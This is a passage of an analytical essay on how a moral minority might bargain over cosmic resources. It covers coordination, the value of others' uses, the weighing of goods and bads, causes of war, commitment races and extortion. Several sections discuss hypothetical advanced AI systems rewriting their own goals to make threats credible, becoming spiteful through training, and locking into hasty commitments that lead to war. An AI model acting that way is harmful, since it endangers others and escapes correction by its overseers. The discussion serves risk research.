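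Sometimes a dictator would fund more of the shared good than even a coordinated group would. Suppose each person wants exactly one unit of private goods, gets nothing from a second, and cares so little about the shared good that they would buy that one unit first even if everyone else matched their contributions. If there are 10,000 units to spend, a dictator spends one on private goods and 9,999 on the shared good, while 1,000 people with equal shares spend 1,000 on private goods and 9,000 on the shared good. Among the preferences that Forethought examined, coordination never reduced spending on shared goods, but spreading power sometimes did.

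People may also prefer to coordinate with a smaller group. Suppose that 1 billion of the world's 10 billion people are nationalists for the same nation. One of them values a unit of spending on copies of himself at 1, on his nation at 0.01 and on the good that all humanity shares at 0.0001. If he coordinates with the other nationalists, each unit he contributes is worth 1 billion × 0.01, or 10 million. If he coordinates with all humanity, it is worth 10 billion × 0.0001, or 1 million, so he will join the nationalists. In general, people prefer the smaller group if they value its good so much more than the larger group's that this outweighs having fewer contributors.

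The good a coalition chooses may not be valuable. Forethought's examples are punishing wrongdoers excessively, which would be bad, and preserving huge regions of space as wilderness, which it treats as having no value. In such cases, the world would be better if people had spent the resources on themselves. Forethought does not expect this to be the main effect, because most people's values are not directly opposed. Coordination might also give others a single target for threats, which would be most dangerous for people who care most about preventing bad outcomes.

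### When the minority gains

The argument helps the minority only if the majority already gives some weight to what the correct view values. If it does, even a very small weight can be enough, and how selfish people are matters much less than which shared good they choose. Premise 1 of the argument from trade required a minority that spends most of its resources on the correct view. With enough coordination, many people who each care slightly about what that view values could take the place of that minority.

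Moral realists have some reason to hope for this, because many people might care at least slightly about doing whatever is in fact best. The best use of resources could then be one of the most widely appealing goods. But people might still prefer to spend resources on something more familiar, such as societies of happy humans, even if other kinds of mind could have far more joy from the same resources. Cooperation with alien civilisations through ECL might make the shared good less narrowly human, although civilisations capable of ECL might all value survival, growth and knowledge whether or not these are good in themselves. For subjectivists, the outlook depends on how closely other people's considered values match their own, so those who expect to be in a minority have less reason for optimism.

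A tax for the shared good can even leave the minority worse off. Let *m* be the minority's share of all resources. Let *v* be the value, on the correct view, of a unit of resources spent on the shared good, as a fraction of that unit's value in its best use. Suppose that value is linear in resources and that other people's private spending adds nothing. Without a tax, the minority secures a fraction *m* of achievable value. If a tax takes a fraction *t* of everyone's resources for the shared good, the fraction secured becomes *tv* + (1 − *t*)*m*, which is higher than *m* only if *v* is greater than *m*.

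Suppose the tax takes 99 per cent of all resources and the shared good is a thousandth as valuable as the best use of them. If the minority holds a millionth of all resources, the tax would raise the value of the future almost a thousandfold, to about 0.1 per cent of achievable value. If it holds 1 per cent, the tax would reduce the value of the future by almost nine-tenths, to about the same level. A minority of that size should seek an exemption from the tax or try to persuade the others to choose a better shared good. When the minority is small, the future would be mostly great only if the shared good were at least about half as valuable as the best use of the same resources.

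## What other people's uses of resources are worth

However well the minority trades, other people will keep some of the resources, perhaps nearly all. The examples so far mostly assumed that how those people use them has no value on the correct view. If those uses have even slightly positive or negative value, that can matter more to a small minority than the terms of any bargain.

Let *s* be the share of resources that the minority controls after trade, and suppose that it puts them to the best possible use. Let *q* be the average worth of a unit of resources in other people's hands, as a fraction of what it would be worth in that best use. If value on the correct view rises in proportion to resources, the value of the future is

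*V* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*q*.

A galaxy that its owner leaves empty has a *q* of 0. Uses that make the world worse have a negative *q*, which can fall below −1 if the worst things are worse than the best things are good.

| Worth of others' uses (*q*) | *V* if *s* is one in a million | *V* if *s* is 1% | *V* if *s* is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50.5% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 10.9% | 46% |
| 0 | 0.0001% | 1% | 40% |
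| −0.01 | −1% | 0.01% | 39.4% |
| −0.1 | −10% | −8.9% | 34% |

A minority with 1 per cent of resources would live in a mostly-great future if *q* were about 0.5, and in a future worse than extinction if *q* were below about −0.0101. For a minority with one part in a million, a *q* of about −0.000001 would cancel everything it achieves. Small minorities also gain a lot from small improvements in what others do. Raising *q* from 0 to 0.01 is worth almost as much to the 1 per cent minority as doubling its holdings.

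### Close to nothing

The case for a *q* near 0 starts with what writers on AI risk call value fragility. If two agents have slightly different values and one optimises the future intensely for its own, the result will probably be worth very little by the other's. This claim concerns the results of pursuing different values and leaves open how people acquire their values. Two people who disagree now might come to share exactly the same values after reflection, and fragility would then be no problem between them.

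The argument depends on what happens at extremes. Today's agreement on goods like health and wealth may not survive once technology lets people pursue their final goals directly, because a society designed to maximize one measure need not contain anything the measure leaves out. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future full of "happiness machines", which feel constant bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. Someone who also values knowledge and friendship might think this future had lost almost all its potential value. If only experience matters, a future of rich and varied human lives might waste nearly as much.

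Dividing the universe among many owners does not in itself make their projects any better. If one owner wants paperclips, another staples and a third thumbtacks, they will all use their shares to make things of little value.

Moorhouse and MacAskill add that the value of different uses of the same resources probably has a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few uses are far better than almost all the rest. Wealth, city sizes and citations of scientific papers follow this pattern, and they think experiences do too. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, and Dostoevsky said much the same of the seconds of bliss that came with his epilepsy. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect both men exaggerated, but point out that the two men's brains were very similar to everyone else's, and that other kinds of mind might have much better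 experiences.

How close *q* comes to 0 depends on how fat the tail is. Suppose that people choose uses without regard to their value on the correct view, and that the best use is the one at the 99.99th percentile. If values follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the best use is worth about 87, and the average use is 57 per cent as good. If instead the natural logarithm of value follows a bell curve, the average use is about 4 per cent as good as the best with a standard deviation of 1, and 0.4 per cent with a standard deviation of 2. Nobody has measured the distribution for the uses that matter here.

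Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that uncertainty helps their case, because someone unsure whether the distribution is fat-tailed should have a fat-tailed expected distribution. They are right about absolute amounts of value, since the rare enormous values dominate the average. But the expected *q* need not be near 0, because *q* compares each use with the best one available in the same scenario. Someone who thinks the bell curve and the fattest of these tails are equally likely should expect a *q* of about 0.29.

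Value fragility is also less general than it sounds, because some small differences in values matter much more than others. Suppose the correct view multiplies the amount of happiness by the amount of knowledge, and a planner has 100 units of resources to divide between them. An even split scores 50 × 50, or 2,500, the maximum. A planner who cares slightly too much about happiness and divides the resources 60 to 40 still scores 2,400, or 96 per cent of the maximum. A planner who doesn't care about knowledge spends everything on happiness and scores 0. Leaving out a value is therefore much more dangerous than giving it slightly the wrong weight, at least when people want a balance of several things.

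People may also not optimise so intensely. Many have several aims at once, follow rules that limit what they will do for any of them, and care mainly about the near future. But this only helps the minority if what people do instead has some value. For example, a paperclip-maker who works less hard doesn't create more happiness by making fewer paperclips.

A more promising reply is that owners may care a little about how the future goes by other people's standards. An owner who gives even a small weight to other people's values will try to include what those people want wherever this means giving up little. Whether that raises *q* much again depends on how specific the best uses are, because caring about others' values helps only if it extends to the strange things they might value most.

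### Worth a good deal

People who pursue their own interests usually want to be healthy, happy and free, and if they succeed, their lives are presumably worth something. Forethought compares this with the growth of wealth. Hardly anyone has tried to make the whole world richer, yet it is vastly richer than it was a few centuries ago, because people gain by working and trading with one another. Perhaps they could produce a very good future in the same unplanned way.

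This hope is strongest if the value of the future is the sum of everyone's well-being, and if goodness is a property of experiences, one that people notice directly when they have them. Anyone who had an extremely valuable experience would then tend to recognise its value and want more. Self-interested people could all end up seeking the same kinds of experience, and those would be the most valuable kinds.

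Forethought takes both assumptions seriously but warns against confidence in either. Even if both are true, the best experiences may be so alien that nobody now alive could have them and remain the same person, much as a bat could not learn what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. Self-interested people would have no reason to create other beings who could have those experiences. They would also have little reason to create extra happy people, and on many views that failure would be the greatest loss. Some things, such as natural beauty, may be valuable without being good for anyone. People also may not pursue their own good. Even if pleasure is all that makes a life go well, many would refuse, perhaps reasonably, to become machines for producing it.

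The other main reason for optimism is that some things are useful for almost any purpose. Whatever people want, they will probably acquire knowledge, build complex systems, accomplish feats of engineering and try to satisfy their own preferences. If any of these is good in itself, nearly everyone will produce some of it. But people produce less of something when they want it only because it is useful than when they want it for its own sake. Forethought gives the example of Alice, who wants to own as many books as possible, and Bob, who buys books because he likes to be well-read. Alice will end up with many more, including some she never opens. Similarly, someone who needs knowledge to build better factories will stop looking for it when more would not improve the factories.

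In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano (2013) roughly estimates that people's preferences about the distant future, taken together, are perhaps 10 times worse than his own, and probably not 1,000 times worse. He judges this by his own view that twice as many happy people make a world twice as good. He argues that people who care most about their own nation or family tend to accept limits set by fairness, and that wanting people of one kind to flourish is not very different from wanting people in general to flourish. With a factor of 10, *q* is 0.1, and a minority with 1 per cent of resources lives in a future worth 10.9 per cent of the best. With a factor of 1,000, the future is worth 1.1 per cent of the best.

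Christiano is much less hopeful about self-interest. He thinks altruists with 1 per cent of all resources would be responsible for most of the world's value. By the formula, the other 99 per cent of resources then have a *q* below about 0.01. Part of his reason is that nothing in self-interest prevents a future in which most resources support machines that feel nothing, or minds that crave survival but never experience joy. His two estimates are compatible because the more optimistic one concerns what people want for the distant future, which he expects to matter more as patient people gain influence. If most people use their galaxies for themselves instead, the lower estimate applies.

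*Should we expect the future to be good*, a critique of Christiano's argument, doubts that people with the right values would make the future go well even if they had disproportionate influence. It argues that so many unknown factors will interact that nobody has a principled way to assign precise probabilities to a good future. The first term of the formula may therefore also be too high. A minority that achieves only half of what its resources could achieve contributes *s*/2 instead of *s*.

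### When the other owners are AI systems

Some of the other owners may be AI systems that do not share human goals. In another post, quoted in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Christiano considers when a future under their control would be valuable. He observes that many people strongly feel they should be happy for humanity's AI descendants, whatever those descendants choose to do. He thinks people feel this way because they compare AI systems to children, and that they could just as well compare them to corporations. Few people would expect a company that spread across the galaxy in pursuit of profit to do much good there. He also distinguishes whether an AI deserves moral consideration from whether what it wants is good, since people might owe an AI kind treatment even if its plans for the universe were worthless.

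*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that the pessimists' view may be based largely on a stereotype of an AI that wants only paperclips. Barnett argues in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that AI systems will learn from human data and so will largely share human social and moral concepts. He would be happy to give them some control of the future, as he would human children.

This makes a random goal such as paperclips less likely, but an AI could share human concepts without sharing human aims, just as a confidence trickster needs to understand honesty well. In a comment on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, one reader suggests that the economy's need for labour will not be the reason most future beings exist, so the owners' choices about what to consume matter more. The reader also concedes that there is no clear and strong case that unaligned AI would be less valuable.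 If AI systems turn out to want what people want, their *q* will be about as high as that of human owners, which may not be very high. On a view that values only experience, it would be much lower if the systems had no experiences and created no beings that did.

### Worse than nothing

The main worry about *q* is that people may cause great suffering while pursuing something else. Owners might treat digital minds as people treat software now, and create vast numbers of them as workers. In animals, pain probably evolved because it steers behaviour effectively. If it also proves an efficient way to control digital workers, owners who don't care about them may have no reason to remove it. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that it would be extremely hard to avoid both creating dangerous AI systems and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration,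 because the two problems interact.

The treatment of animals shows how large such harms can become even when most people do not intend them. Humans slaughter about 200 million chickens a day. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering from animal farming may outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being, so that the world may be no better overall than it was centuries ago. Settlers could take animal farming to other planets. They could also create wild ecosystems there, and might regard them as their finest achievement, even though most of the animals would starve or be eaten when young.

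Past reforms often happened because the victims protested, but chickens cannot organise or go on strike. Forethought points out that designers could also make digital minds that never complain.

Some people may want suffering for its own sake, as punishment. A digital prisoner wouldn't have to age or die, so a sentence could last for millions of years. Even if few people wanted this, a small amount of extreme suffering could be worse than a large amount of mild suffering.

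On critical-level views in population ethics, *q* could be negative even if nobody suffered. These views count a new life as an improvement only if its well-being exceeds some positive threshold. A galaxy of contented digital workers who each exist for an hour and then shut down might therefore make the future worse, because each life contains too little happiness to reach the threshold.

The usual reply, that technology will remove the reasons for causing harm, is persuasive for harms that serve a practical purpose. People eat farmed meat because they like it and it is cheap, not because they want animals to suffer, and laboratories might one day grow better meat without animals. Digital workers who enjoyed their work might be just as productive as those who feared punishment. The reply is less persuasive for punishment or wild nature, where some people value the thing that causes the suffering.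 It also depends on owners being willing to switch, and a slight extra cost could stop someone who does not think digital minds matter.

The fat-tail argument supports the pessimists, but a second reply turns it against them by applying it to harms. If almost all uses of resources are far less good than the best, harms that people cause by accident are probably far less bad than the worst harms possible. Suppose that accidental suffering is a hundredth as bad, per unit of resources, as the best use is good. Even if other people spent all their resources on things that caused such suffering, a minority that put 1 per cent of the total to the best use would just about outweigh it. If the minority had only one part in a million, the suffering would outweigh the good it did if other people spent more than about one ten-thousandth of their resources in this way.

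Together, these arguments make it most likely that *q* is close to 0 if the correct view is linear and the best uses are very specific. They do not establish whether *q* is slightly above or below 0, which determines whether the future is better than extinction when the minority is tiny.

### How bads weigh against goods

The formula treats value as a simple sum, but moral views can combine goods and bads in several ways. If we define units so that one unit of bads cancels one unit of goods when the two are weighted equally, someone could still give bads more weight, as people do when they think preventing agony matters more than creating joy. Bads could also have a larger effect on total value because the same resources produce more of them.

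If value has an upper limit, the ranking of outcomes can also depend on how goods and bads are combined. Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods and then applies the limit. Separate aggregation applies one curve to the goods and another to the bads, and then subtracts. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare 10 units of goods and 1 of bads with 5 units of goods and none of bads. Using the bounded function *r*/(*r* + 1) again, joint aggregation gives the first outcome 9/10, or 0.90, and the second 5/6, or 0.83. Separate aggregation gives the first outcome 10/11 − 1/2, or 0.41, and leaves the second at 0.83, so it reverses the ranking.

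The choice of method can also determine whether a future counts as better than extinction. Suppose a civilisation produces 1,000 units of goods and 10 of bads, when it could have produced 1,010 of goods and no bads. The table gives the value of this future as a fraction of the value of the best future the civilisation could have produced.

| How the view combines goods and bads | Value of the same future |
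|---|---|
| Linear, equal weight | 0.98 |
| Linear, bads count 200 times as much | −0.99 |
| Bounded, joint aggregation | almost 1 |
| Bounded, separate aggregation, same limit for goods and bads | 0.09 |
| Bounded, separate aggregation, limit for bads twice as high | −0.82 |
| Goods bounded, bads unbounded, separate aggregation | −9.0 |

In the separate cases, the goods have almost reached their limit, so the last 990 units of goods add very little, while the first 10 units of bads still count heavily. Satiable views therefore lose much of their advantage. On such a view, one good solar system may bring the goods more than halfway to their limit. But if the limit for bads is the same, one solar system's worth of bads among all the galaxies would keep the future from being mostly great.

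Joint aggregation avoids this extreme sensitivity but also has strange results. Suppose a million galaxies of misery exactly cancel out a million galaxies of happiness. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would then turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly-great one. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this hard to believe.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also reject any meaningful lower limit on how bad a world can score. If a world is already close to such a limit, further suffering barely changes its score, however much is added. On a view with separate aggregation, it could then be right to add immense suffering to gain a little happiness. On a view with joint aggregation, it could be right to take a 50-50 gamble between adding immense suffering and adding enough happiness to make up for the existing misery. They therefore think the least implausible bounded views may be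 those with separate aggregation and no lower limit. These are also the views on which other people's harmful uses of resources do the most damage.

### Buying better uses

The minority should therefore bargain over both how many resources other people keep and how they use them. Forethought notes that a minority that cares about digital minds could considerably improve those minds' lives if the majority had to give up little for this.

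Suppose the minority has 1 per cent of all resources, and the majority's *q* is −0.05 because of the conditions in which it employs digital workers. The future is then worth about −4 per cent of the best. Decent conditions would take a thousandth of the majority's resources and raise its *q* to 0.05. The minority could supply that full amount with about a tenth of its own resources, and the future would then be worth about 5.9 per cent. If the minority used that tenth on its own projects instead, it would gain only 0.1 percentage points of value there and forgo nearly 10 points from the majority's resources.

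Such deals work best when owners cause harm out of indifference. They require offering much more when the harm is part of what the owner values. Someone who wants wrongdoers to suffer, or who loves wild nature as it is, may demand a great deal to give that up, or refuse any offer.

The majority in the example could also ask for much more than it would give up. Even if the minority handed over everything it owned in return for decent conditions, the future would be worth 5 per cent instead of −4 per cent. A majority that knew this could take almost all of the minority's resources without planning any extra harm.

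Payment could also encourage people to plan harm they would not otherwise have caused. For example, an owner might build cruel farms in order to be paid to close them. The minority might do better to negotiate a single agreement before space settlement begins, offering one payment in return for a ban on the worst treatment everywhere. Nobody could then earn more by building more farms later. But people could still exaggerate during the negotiations how many farms they had intended to build.

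## Why parties who could both gain may still fight

A bargain helps the minority only if the parties reach it and keep it. Nations often go to war when both would have done better to settle. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats this as a puzzle. War destroys things, so both sides would gain by agreeing in advance to whatever division it would have produced.

Suppose a majority and a minority both claim 100 galaxies. If they fight, the majority has a 90 per cent chance of winning them all, and each side loses the equivalent of five galaxies in the fighting, whoever wins. The majority expects 85 galaxies from a war and the minority expects five. Both prefer any division that gives the minority more than five galaxies and fewer than 15. In general, if *p* is the majority's chance of winning, and *a* and *b* are the fractions of the stakes that the majority and minority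 respectively lose in the fighting, both prefer peace whenever the majority's share is between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. This holds as long as neither side likes gambling for its own sake and the stakes can be divided.

The absence of a world government explains why states can fight, but not why they choose to when a deal would leave both better off. Fearon finds two explanations convincing: each side has private information and reasons to lie about it, and nobody can enforce the promises they make to each other. He thinks a third explanation, that the stakes cannot be divided, is possible but weaker. He leaves aside irrational leaders and leaders who benefit from wars while others suffer the harm. Superintelligent advisers might make irrational wars rarer, but they would do less to restrain a ruler who benefits from war.

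*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond 2025) applies the same ideas to AI systems, listing unequal information and commitment problems among seven risk factors for groups of AI agents. Forethought expects superintelligent negotiators, which would help when nobody has noticed a possible deal or when haggling takes too much time or effort. But Fearon's explanations apply even when talking takes no time or effort.

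### Secrets and bluffs

War can break out because both sides are confident. If the majority is sure it would win and the minority puts its own chances at 30 per cent, the majority will accept no fewer than 95 galaxies and the minority no fewer than 25, so no division would satisfy both. Sharing what they know could make a deal possible, since rational people with the same evidence should agree about the odds, but Fearon argues that the two sides often can't do this because each has a reason to lie.

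Suppose both sides agree that the majority has a 90 per cent chance of winning, but the majority does not know how much a war would hurt the minority. The harm could be equivalent to losing eight galaxies, in which case the minority would accept an offer of two, or to losing one, in which case it would accept nothing below nine. If the majority offers nine, the minority will accept either way, and the majority keeps 91 of the 100 galaxies. If the majority offers two, it keeps 98 if the minority accepts, but a refusal leads to a war with an expected value to the majority of 85. The low offer is better on average if the majority thinks the chance of acceptance is above 46 per cent. If it thinks the chance is 70 per cent, a rational majority makes the low offer and runs a 30 per cent risk of war. The minority cannot prevent this by announcing that war would hurt it little, because it would say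 so whether or not it was true.

In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military action against Serbia, but German leaders had expected "blustering" and took little notice. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had no good way to correct the Russians. The Russians would not have believed Japan's claims about the quality of its army, and revealing its plan of attack would have made the plan less likely to work.

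Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, suggests that advanced AI systems could solve this problem by each making a copy of itself and letting the copies inspect each other. The copies would report back only the facts needed for a deal. This way, Japan could have proved its strength without revealing its plan. Sometimes the ability to prove strength is enough to make every party reveal how strong it is. The strongest party proves its strength, the next strongest must then do the same to avoid seeming weaker than it is, and so on, until any party that stays silent is assumed to be weak.

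Clifton also sees limits to inspection. There may be no short way to describe how willing a vast civilisation is to fight, so others might have to run resource-intensive simulations of it to find out. They might also be unable to check that it had shown them everything. And a minority that dreads war has a reason to oppose inspection, even though inspection would prevent war. If the majority in the example thought the low offer would probably fail, it would offer nine galaxies to be safe, even to a minority that dreaded war. If inspection revealed that dread, the minority would get two.

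*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether a particular crisis ends in war depends partly on chance. If so, inspectors who uncovered most but not all secrets might make wars less frequent without ruling them out.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two sides with no secrets from each other may still fight if power is shifting. Suppose a minority and a majority are dividing 100 galaxies, and each would lose the equivalent of five in a war. The minority has a 40 per cent chance of winning today, but in ten years the majority's better weapons will have cut this to 10 per cent. Fighting now is worth 35 galaxies to the minority and 55 to the majority, so both would prefer a permanent division that gives the minority 40. But in ten years the minority would accept anything above five rather than fight, and the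 majority would have every reason to take back the rest. The majority could not make up for this by handing over all 100 galaxies until then, because ten years is worth very little compared with a future of billions of years. The minority therefore attacks now. Fearon stresses that a declining power may attack to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear being attacked.

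A rising power can sometimes avoid such a war by giving away part of its new strength. It could also bind itself never to use that strength against its rival, if the rival could check. Clifton describes a "value handshake", in which AI systems build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an artificial general intelligence might rewrite its own goals to make its promises more believable, though others would need to see those goals at least partly.

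If such methods work, they remove the commitment problem, but they may come too late. Clifton warns that AI systems may be able to start destructive wars before they can build successors that their rivals trust. A system that stopped to make itself more transparent might also fall behind a rival that did not. Binding contracts could be most needed before anyone can write them, because power may shift fastest in that period.

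The technology could also be used for aggression. Miller and colleagues expect an AI to change its goals to threaten others as well as to cooperate with them. Clifton adds that small improvements in credibility could increase the losses from conflict, even if perfect credibility and openness would eliminate the kinds of war Fearon describes.

### Stakes that cannot be divided

If two groups want the same holy site and neither will accept half of it, there may be no division that both prefer to war. Fearon doubts that many disputes are like this, because one side can usually pay the other, concede something else or agree to take turns. The two sides can also draw lots with the same odds that a war would give them, which avoids the losses of fighting. Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. In the dispute over the Spanish throne that set off the Franco-Prussian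 War, the rival princes could in theory have alternated as king, but this would have broken too many conventions for anyone to propose it.

Clifton points out that the loser of a lottery for a holy site has no reason to give up the site unless something binds the loser to the result. Indivisibility is therefore largely a commitment problem, which good contracts would solve.

Contracts cannot help when people think it is sacrilege to let a lottery decide who gets a holy site. Some moral demands also apply everywhere in space. A group that wants nobody anywhere to create suffering minds will not be content with a larger share of the galaxies. It can still bargain if it thinks less suffering is better than more, but if it considers even one violation intolerable, there may be nothing to offer it.

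People like this may prefer war to every available settlement. Clifton mentions two other extreme cases, pure spite and a wish to punish the other side forever for refusing one's terms. He thinks both are unlikely, but milder versions still leave less room for agreement. In the example of 100 galaxies, suppose each galaxy the minority holds bothers the majority as much as losing half a galaxy of its own. The most the majority would concede then falls from 15 galaxies to about 11.7. Clifton warns that training could make AI systems spiteful if it rewards them for beating their opponents, because a system can then improve its ranking by harming a rival.

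### Commitments made in haste

Binding commitments can also cause wars. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other must swerve or crash. If both throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, they crash.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that AI systems could face this situation on a huge scale. An agent that looks only at the consequences of its actions will give in to a rival's firm commitment whenever resisting would be worse. Each agent therefore gains by committing before its rivals do, even if it has not finished thinking. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that both resolve to punish bullies. One regards demanding more than the Nash solution as bullying, while the other regards demanding more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as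 bullying. When they meet, their commitments lock them into total war.

In the earlier example of one near galaxy and 1,000 far ones, one of these solutions gave the minority 990 far galaxies and the other gave it about 901. Both sides would gain from either deal. But if the minority had committed to fighting unless it got 990, and the majority to conceding no more than 901, they would go to war over 89 galaxies.

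Faster thinking and better verification do not necessarily prevent conflict. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AI systems that can each build a successor bound to demand 60 per cent of a disputed resource. If verification takes time, both may lock in the demand before either learns what the other has done. They could avoid this by agreeing that no commitment takes effect until both sides have seen it, but they would have to agree before either started.

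The agenda's proposed remedy is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. For example, the two AI systems could keep their demands of 60 per cent but agree that, if the demands clash, they will accept a loss much milder than war. They do not have to agree on what is fair, and the change need not shift bargaining power. DiGiovanni warns that parties may still not adopt the scheme, because they have already made commitments that rule it out or because someone has undermined the others' reasons to join. For instance, one side might start to demand more once a clash would do less harm.

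Finding an improvement can also be difficult. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) gives efficient methods for working out whether one exists in some cases, and shows that other cases are NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Tests on AI models are at an early stage. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a plan for checking whether models reason or act in ways that would block such agreements.

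The post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that superintelligence could easily handle such races, but in April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author now claims only that the proposed solution might stop a small conflict between commitments from turning into a disaster. Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races are a big problem. People rarely fight wars of this kind today, but he replies that people also can't bind themselves for life by editing their own code. Advanced AI seems more likely to worsen commitment races than any other cause of war discussed here.

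### Racing and arming

Groups that never fight can still waste much of what they might have shared. Suppose several equal groups race to claim some galaxies, and each wins galaxies in proportion to what it spends on the race. Each group keeps spending until one more unit of spending would win it only one more unit of value. With two groups, each spends a quarter of what the prize is worth, so half of the value is lost. With ten groups, each spends 9 per cent, so 90 per cent is lost.

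These figures assume that the groups have that much to spend. A group that owns only one solar system cannot spend a quarter of a galaxy, so the direct waste would be small if the race ended when the first probes left. But it could be enormous if settlers used up each star system they reached to launch the next probes sooner.

The groups would hurry mainly because each fears that another will launch first. Waiting a century would lose only a minute fraction of the total resources, because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach over billions of years. Tomasik's proposal to divide the universe before the first probes leave would remove this pressure if the groups could trust one another not to launch early. But a secret launch would be very tempting, since nothing could overtake a probe that left first at almost the speed of light. A race would also leave less time for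 moral reflection, so people would have fewer chances to discover the correct view before they commit the resources.

Military spending is a more lasting loss. If every group spends a fifth of its resources on weapons and defences forever, that fifth is unavailable for other purposes even if they never fight. Disarmament treaties would recover these resources, but they depend on the same verification and binding commitments as any other peace agreement.

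### Attack and defence across interstellar distances

How much groups race and arm depends on whether it is easier to attack or to defend. Fearon shows that a large enough advantage from striking first leaves no stable peace. Suppose the majority has a 95 per cent chance of winning the 100 galaxies if it strikes first and an 80 per cent chance if the minority does. If each side loses the equivalent of five galaxies by fighting, striking first is worth 90 galaxies to the majority and 15 to the minority. These add up to 105, so no division of the 100 galaxies can give both sides enough to make them hold back. Fearon doubts that this extreme case explains many real wars, since European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first but had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. A smaller advantage leaves some deals possible but makes them harder to find.

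An advantage in attack can also discourage war. If it makes total victory and total defeat more likely and a stalemate less likely, parties that care most about survival have more reason to settle.

Long distances seem to favour the defender in some ways. An attacker must carry its forces between the stars, while the defender can draw on the energy and matter of a whole star system. To capture the system intact, the attacker must also slow its ships down when they arrive. Eventually, the expansion of the universe will put most distant galaxies beyond one another's reach, so their owners will be safe from each other.

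Other facts favour the attacker. Ships that travel 1,000 light years at 99 per cent of the speed of light arrive only about ten years after the light from their launch. At half the speed of light, they would give the defender 1,000 years of warning. A single kilogram moving at 99 per cent of the speed of light carries about as much energy as 130 million tons of TNT, so destroying a settlement may take far fewer resources than capturing it. The attacker can also concentrate on one target, while the defender has to protect them all.

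If defence were easy, a small minority could keep distant galaxies without spending much on weapons. But this would also intensify the race to settle them, because whoever arrived first could stay forever, and the minority would have no way to enforce promises about how others treat digital minds. If attack were easy, early claims would be less valuable, weapons would be more valuable, and each side would have more reason to strike first.

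Nobody knows which will be easier, because the answer depends on weapons and defences that do not yet exist. This uncertainty could lead to war. A group that had secretly tested a new weapon would know its chances better than its rivals did, but it might lose its advantage if it proved its strength to them, as Japan might have in 1904.

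## Threats and extortion

A group can also get its way by threatening harm unless others meet its demands. Forethought warns that this could undo much of the gain from trade. Both parties to a trade can agree that their deal leaves the world no worse, whereas the target of a threat may wish the other party had never existed.

### Offers and threats

Forethought explains how threats differ from trades by comparing each with what would have happened without the other party. Suppose Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice does not, and she says she will mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. Without Alice, Bob would have kept his resources and the animals would not have suffered. Because of her threat, he must either give up resources or let the animals suffer. If she had instead offered to sell him a galaxy, he could have refused and been just as well off as he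 would have been without her.

The baseline gives an odd result when someone already has a harmful habit. Suppose Alice runs a cruel farm because she likes the meat, and offers to close it for a price. Bob would prefer a world without Alice or her farm, so her offer counts as a threat. But it is the same kind of deal that Victoria made with Paul, who gave up meat in return for her donations. Whether such an offer is extortion depends on what Alice would do if she had no hope of payment. Bob is buying an improvement if she would keep the farm anyway, but she is extorting him if she built it only to sell its closure.

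In his 1969 essay *Coercion*, the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing a proposal with the expected course of events, and noted that "expected" can mean what usually happens or what morality requires. In one of his examples, an owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what the owner ought to do. Nozick suggested that when the two baselines conflict, the right one may be whichever the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, so by this test the proposal is a threat.

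Morality also matters when someone refuses to do good that would take little effort. Suppose Alice could save a forest that Bob loves from fire by pressing a button, and demands half his wealth for doing it. The forest would have burned without her, so her arrival has not made Bob worse off. But if people have a duty to help when it takes almost no effort, Bob was entitled to expect her help, and she is threatening to withhold it. The table shows how the three baselines classify each case.

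| Alice's proposal | Baseline: Alice never existed | Baseline: Alice has no hope of payment | Baseline: Alice does her duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take payment for not building a cruel farm she does not want | threat | threat | threat |
| Take payment for closing a cruel farm she runs for its meat | threat | offer | threat, if such farms are wrong |
| Take payment for saving the forest | offer | offer, unless she would have saved it anyway | threat, if she has a duty to help |

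The most useful baseline for a minority deciding whom to pay is what the other party would do without hope of payment. If the minority instead refused every deal with people who were already doing wrong, it could not buy better conditions for digital workers, which may be one of its best bargains. But the baseline depends on the other party's motives, which the minority cannot observe. This is Ord's problem of counterfactual trust. Motives can also be mixed. Alice might build ten farms because she wants the meat and another ninety because she hopes to be paid to close them.

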